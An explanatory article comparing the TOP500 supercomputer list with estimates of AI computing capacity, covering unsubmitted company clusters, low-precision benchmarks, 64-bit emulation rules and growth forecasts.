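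## Does the list still track the computing power used for AI?

The list no longer tracks the computing power used for AI, because most of the hardware that companies buy for AI never appears on it. It is still a fair guide to publicly funded scientific computing. The world's stock of AI chips, weighted by speed, roughly tripled in 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. The list's aggregate performance grew 31 percent in the year to November 2026. The two measures differ because companies submit few of their AI clusters, HPL requires 64-bit arithmetic that AI rarely uses, and estimates of AI capacity often count every chip in service instead of single machines.

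### Company clusters on and off the list

Some companies do submit AI systems to the list. Balci's *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* names Nvidia, Microsoft Azure, SoftBank, NTT, the cloud provider Nebius and the translation company DeepL, among others. The fastest of these systems is Microsoft's Eagle, which ranks seventh at 561.2 petaflop/s.

SoftBank's CHIE-4 reaches about 135 petaflop/s on HPL, a quarter of Eagle's speed. StorageNewsletter's *SC25* (2025) ranked it fifth in the world with 3.3 exaflop/s, but that score would make it the fastest machine on the list, so it must come from HPL-MxP, a separate benchmark that permits low-precision arithmetic. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives CHIE-4's HPL-MxP result as 24.4 times its HPL score, which implies the HPL speed above.

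Eagle is a small part of what Microsoft runs. Its core count in TOP500's table, 2,073,600, matches 1,800 servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, or 14,400 H100s. Epoch AI puts the AI computing capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at the equivalent of 450,000 H100s in April 2026. By that measure, Eagle is about 3 percent the size of Fairwater.

Some clusters that never appear on the list would probably lead it. In March 2025 Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 Nvidia chips, mostly H100s. Eagle reaches 39 teraflop/s per H100 on HPL. At the same speed per chip, Colossus would reach 7.8 exaflop/s, three and a half times LineShine's score. Larger machines are usually less efficient, but Colossus would have to lose more than 70 percent of that speed to fall behind LineShine.

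Most explanations for this come from observers, not from the companies. Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*, writes that AI providers and hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centres) "really never started submitting". He used to work on Microsoft's AI supercomputers and now works for VAST Data, which sells storage to AI companies. In *HPC In An AI World*, a commentary on an essay about scientific computing, he argues that HPL scores used to help convince politicians and other funders that a laboratory was doing good work. He says politicians now understand "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" or "gigawatts", which can be stated without a benchmark.

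Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, calls running HPL on private clusters a distraction. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, or about $1.7 million an hour, for one xAI data centre and part of another. The JUPITER Booster run that passed one exaflop/s took two hours and seven minutes. A run of that length would use up to $3.6 million of Anthropic's rented time, not counting tuning or failed attempts. That is a tiny share of the annual bill, so cost alone probably doesn't keep companies off the list; they also have little to gain from a ranking.

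### Low-precision chips and the 64-bit rule

Companies train and run AI models mainly in 16-bit or shorter numbers, because the models tolerate rounding errors that would ruin many simulations. Numbers with fewer bits take less memory, and the circuits that multiply them take much less space on a chip. An H100 peaks at about 1,000 teraflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about 15 times its 64-bit peak of about 67.

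A machine's HPL-MxP score reflects its faster low-precision arithmetic. Under the rules on the HPL-AI website, the program solves a system of linear equations in two stages. It first factorises the matrix in low precision, which takes nearly all the arithmetic, and gets an approximate solution. It then improves that solution with an iterative method in 64-bit arithmetic until it is as accurate as an ordinary 64-bit solution. The iterative method uses the low-precision factors to keep the number of steps small. The program also generates the matrix differently from HPL, so the two benchmarks solve slightly different problems.

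These are the results for June 2026, with CHIE-4's from the previous November:

| System | HPL, exaflop/s | HPL-MxP, exaflop/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| CHIE-4 | about 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 |

LineShine leads on HPL but reaches less than half of El Capitan's speed on HPL-MxP, because it has no accelerators. CHIE-4 is 16 times slower than LineShine on HPL but only 2.4 times slower on HPL-MxP.

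HPL-MxP is not yet a substitute for the main list as a record of AI hardware. Submission is also voluntary, and the rules were unclear. Lockwood reports that AIST, a Japanese research institute, ran the benchmark at both 16-bit and 8-bit precision, and its ABCI 3.0 system held both sixth and tenth place.

Chipmakers have been giving 64-bit arithmetic less priority. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, has similar 64-bit speed but more than twice the 8-bit speed, and its B300 reaches only a little over one 64-bit teraflop/s. *HPC In An AI World* (Reed, 2026) points out that the hyperscalers also design their own chips, such as Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia, while scientific computing is too small and poor a market to compete. Google's TPUs have no 64-bit units at all. TOP500 accepts only general-purpose systems that can solve a range of scientific problems, so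 an owner who wanted to list a large TPU cluster would struggle to do so.

Software can produce 64-bit results on low-precision units. The best-known method, the Ozaki scheme, dates from 2012 (Mukunoki, 2025, *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*). It splits each matrix of long numbers into several matrices of short ones. If A = A₁ + A₂ + A₃ and B = B₁ + B₂ + B₃, the product AB is the sum of nine products, from A₁B₁ to A₃B₃. The low-precision units can calculate each of these without rounding errors, and the program adds them up at full precision. Real implementations may need more pieces. The method saves time when short multiplications are faster than 64-bit ones by a factor greater than the number of short products needed. Nvidia advertises 200 teraflop/s of emulated 64-bit arithmetic for its Rubin chip (TechBriefly, 2026, *nvidia rubin gpus 200 teraflops fp64 from software emulation*), three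 times the H100's hardware peak.

TOP500 doesn't count such results. Its rules exclude methods that "emulate floating-point arithmetic in software using integer arithmetic". Some versions of the Ozaki scheme use 8-bit floating-point units instead of integers, but the rules also require the operations themselves to be in double precision (64-bit).

Lockwood objects that the rule rewards 64-bit hardware when it should reward solving the equations. An emulated run can meet the same accuracy test in less time. Part of the case against emulation concerns accuracy in other programs. Nicholas Malaya of the chipmaker AMD told TechBriefly's source that small errors propagate through a simulation until it blows up. HPL checks its own answer, so this objection matters more for scientific users than for the ranking. Continuity is a better argument for the rule. If TOP500 admitted emulation, scores would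 jump on hardware that had not changed, creating a break in the growth record. Other people may soon make the decision, since the founders are handing the list to SIGHPC, the high-performance computing group of the computing society ACM.

### Growth of the largest AI machines

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses the closest thing to a TOP500 for AI, a dataset of about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. The data come mainly from company announcements, TOP500 entries with many GPUs, and Epoch AI's records of notable AI models. To qualify, a system had to contain AI chips, be on a single campus and, when it began operating, have at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. Performance is measured as the chips' advertised peak, not a benchmark result.

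Pilz and colleagues fitted growth rates to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they first ran. The 16-bit performance of these systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The performance of leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and that of leading public systems by 1.9. Companies owned about 40 percent of total performance in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025.

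Based on estimates of chip production and sales, the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the AI supercomputer capacity that fits the definition. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Governments disclose more than companies do, so the dataset probably understates the companies' share. The growth rates depend on whether the dataset includes the largest machines of each year. Finding those is easier than finding every machine, but missing one secret cluster could still change the rates.

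The paper compares its annual growth factor of 2.5 with Benhari and colleagues' 1.45 for the TOP500, but the 1.45 figure does not fit the list's full record. A better comparison is the performance of the No. 1 system, which has grown by a factor of 1.41 a year since June 2018. The paper's conclusion still holds, because the leading AI machines grew much faster than either figure.

Lower precision explains surprisingly little of this difference. El Capitan has 22 percent of Colossus's 16-bit performance. Colossus's 200,000 chips have a combined 64-bit peak of about 13.4 exaflop/s, and El Capitan's Rpeak of 2.821 is 21 percent of that. So Colossus was nearly five times as large by either measure. Summit, the leading machine of 2019, gives the same answer. In 16-bit arithmetic, El Capitan is about 13 times as fast as Summit, and on HPL it is 15 times as fast as Summit was on its debut. (The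 paper's figure for Summit, 3.5 × 10^19 flop/s, must be ten times too high, because the paper also puts Colossus at over 50 times Summit's speed.)

Higher spending explains more of the gap. Summit cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, while Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in Colossus cost $7 billion. The list therefore missed the growth of AI computing on H100s mainly because those machines were not on it, but it would miss part of the growth on newer chips even if owners submitted their machines.

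### Estimates of all AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. Buyers need time to install chips, so about 16 million were in use if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total then, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's data on chip owners. They rent much of that capacity to other companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

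The ownership data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, and are weaker before 2023. Each chip is converted to H100-equivalents using its highest 8-bit speed, which ignores memory and networking. Two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore perform quite differently in practice.

Epoch AI's figures for single sites come closer to what the No. 1 series measures. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The record rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus in September 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. The trend is based on nine successive records, set at only five sites in less than two years, and on estimates of the hardware inside buildings that outsiders mostly cannot enter. A site can also house several separate clusters, whereas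 an HPL score requires the whole machine to work on one problem.

### The misleading ratio of 1,000

Dividing the AI total by the list's total gives a spectacular number. At 10^15 flop/s for each H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips sold by the end of 2025 come to

20 million × 10^15 flop/s = 2 × 10^22 flop/s = 20,000 exaflop/s

The 500 listed systems total 19.57 exaflop/s, about a thousandth of the figure for AI chips. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the AI figure is a theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic for every chip sold, while the list total is the measured speed of 500 machines in 64-bit arithmetic on the HPL benchmark. El Capitan, one of the 500, has a 16-bit peak of about 44 exaflop/s, more than twice the HPL total of the entire list.

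The same calculation with the H100's 64-bit peak gives

20 million × 67 × 10^12 flop/s = 1,340 exaflop/s

or 68 times the list's total. This is an upper limit for that stock of chips, because it assumes that every H100-equivalent has as much 64-bit hardware as a real H100. A B200 counts as more than two H100-equivalents but has roughly the 64-bit speed of one, and a TPU has none. Using Eagle's measured 39 teraflop/s per chip instead of the peak lowers the limit to 780 exaflop/s, or 40 times the list's total. Leaving out chips that buyers had not yet installed lowers it to between 24 and 32 times.

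The comparison also understates the gap in one way, because the chip count dates from the end of 2025 and the list from November 2026, and companies have installed many more chips since the count. Even so, the gap in 64-bit arithmetic is probably a factor of between 10 and 100, and most of the factor of 1,000 comes from comparing different kinds of arithmetic.

The list would also total 780 exaflop/s today if it had kept growing at its pre-2013 rate, but this is a coincidence. The 780 exaflop/s of AI hardware is an upper limit, and the list had fallen well behind its old trend years before companies bought AI chips in such numbers, so the match doesn't show that the missing growth went into AI.

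### "AI factories"

The list's organisers discussed the November 2026 edition, which had record-low turnover, with the trade publication Network World. According to 翁, they said that more and more new hardware was going into large AI clusters. They took this as a sign that growth had moved to "AI factories", and from capability systems, which are built to run one very large problem, to capacity systems, which handle many jobs for many users.

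The sales and ownership estimates support the first part of this. The list itself cannot, because it omits machines that nobody submits. According to Lockwood, Strohmaier was more cautious a year earlier, when he told the TOP500 session that growth had slowed tremendously but that "we don't have proof" of the reason. The second part is less convincing for the largest sites, because companies also use them to train single models across very many chips.

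AI demand affects the machines that are still submitted. Strohmaier noted in November 2025 that systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, were only starting to appear, and suggested that scientific centres were uneasy about them. Lockwood thinks those centres instead have to wait until Nvidia has filled the hyperscalers' orders. If he is right, the list now lags behind the newest hardware even for scientific centres, the users it covers best.

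The list remains valuable for those users. Each HPL score comes from a timed run under rules that have kept results comparable for 33 years, whereas Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents has not been measured. A speaker quoted in HPCwire's *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (2024) defended the benchmark on these grounds, as a single measure of past exponential growth, provided that it doesn't drive the design of future machines. The Next Platform (2025) calls the list an important indicator that does not cover the whole market.

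### Forecasts

The list's growth rate would have been a poor basis for forecasting AI hardware. The capacity of the largest AI site grew from 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025 to 760,000 in late May 2026. It would have reached about 320,000 if it had grown 1.45 times a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues quote for the TOP500, and about 640,000 at the rate of 2.5 times a year from their own data.

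Pilz and colleagues project that, if their trend continues, the leading machine in 2030 would reach 2 × 10^22 flop/s, use two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and draw 9 gigawatts of power. That one machine would match the combined 16-bit peak performance of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main obstacle.

Strohmaier made a far more modest forecast for the list in May 2024, when he said not to expect a ten-exaflop system by 2030, according to HPCwire. His forecast looks right so far. At its growth rate since 2018, the No. 1 system would reach about 6 exaflop/s in November 2029 and 9 a year later. But Colossus already had a 64-bit peak above 13 exaflop/s in March 2025, though it would probably have scored below 8 on HPL. A company could build a ten-exaflop machine well before 2030, and the forecast would still hold for the list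 if the company didn't submit a result.
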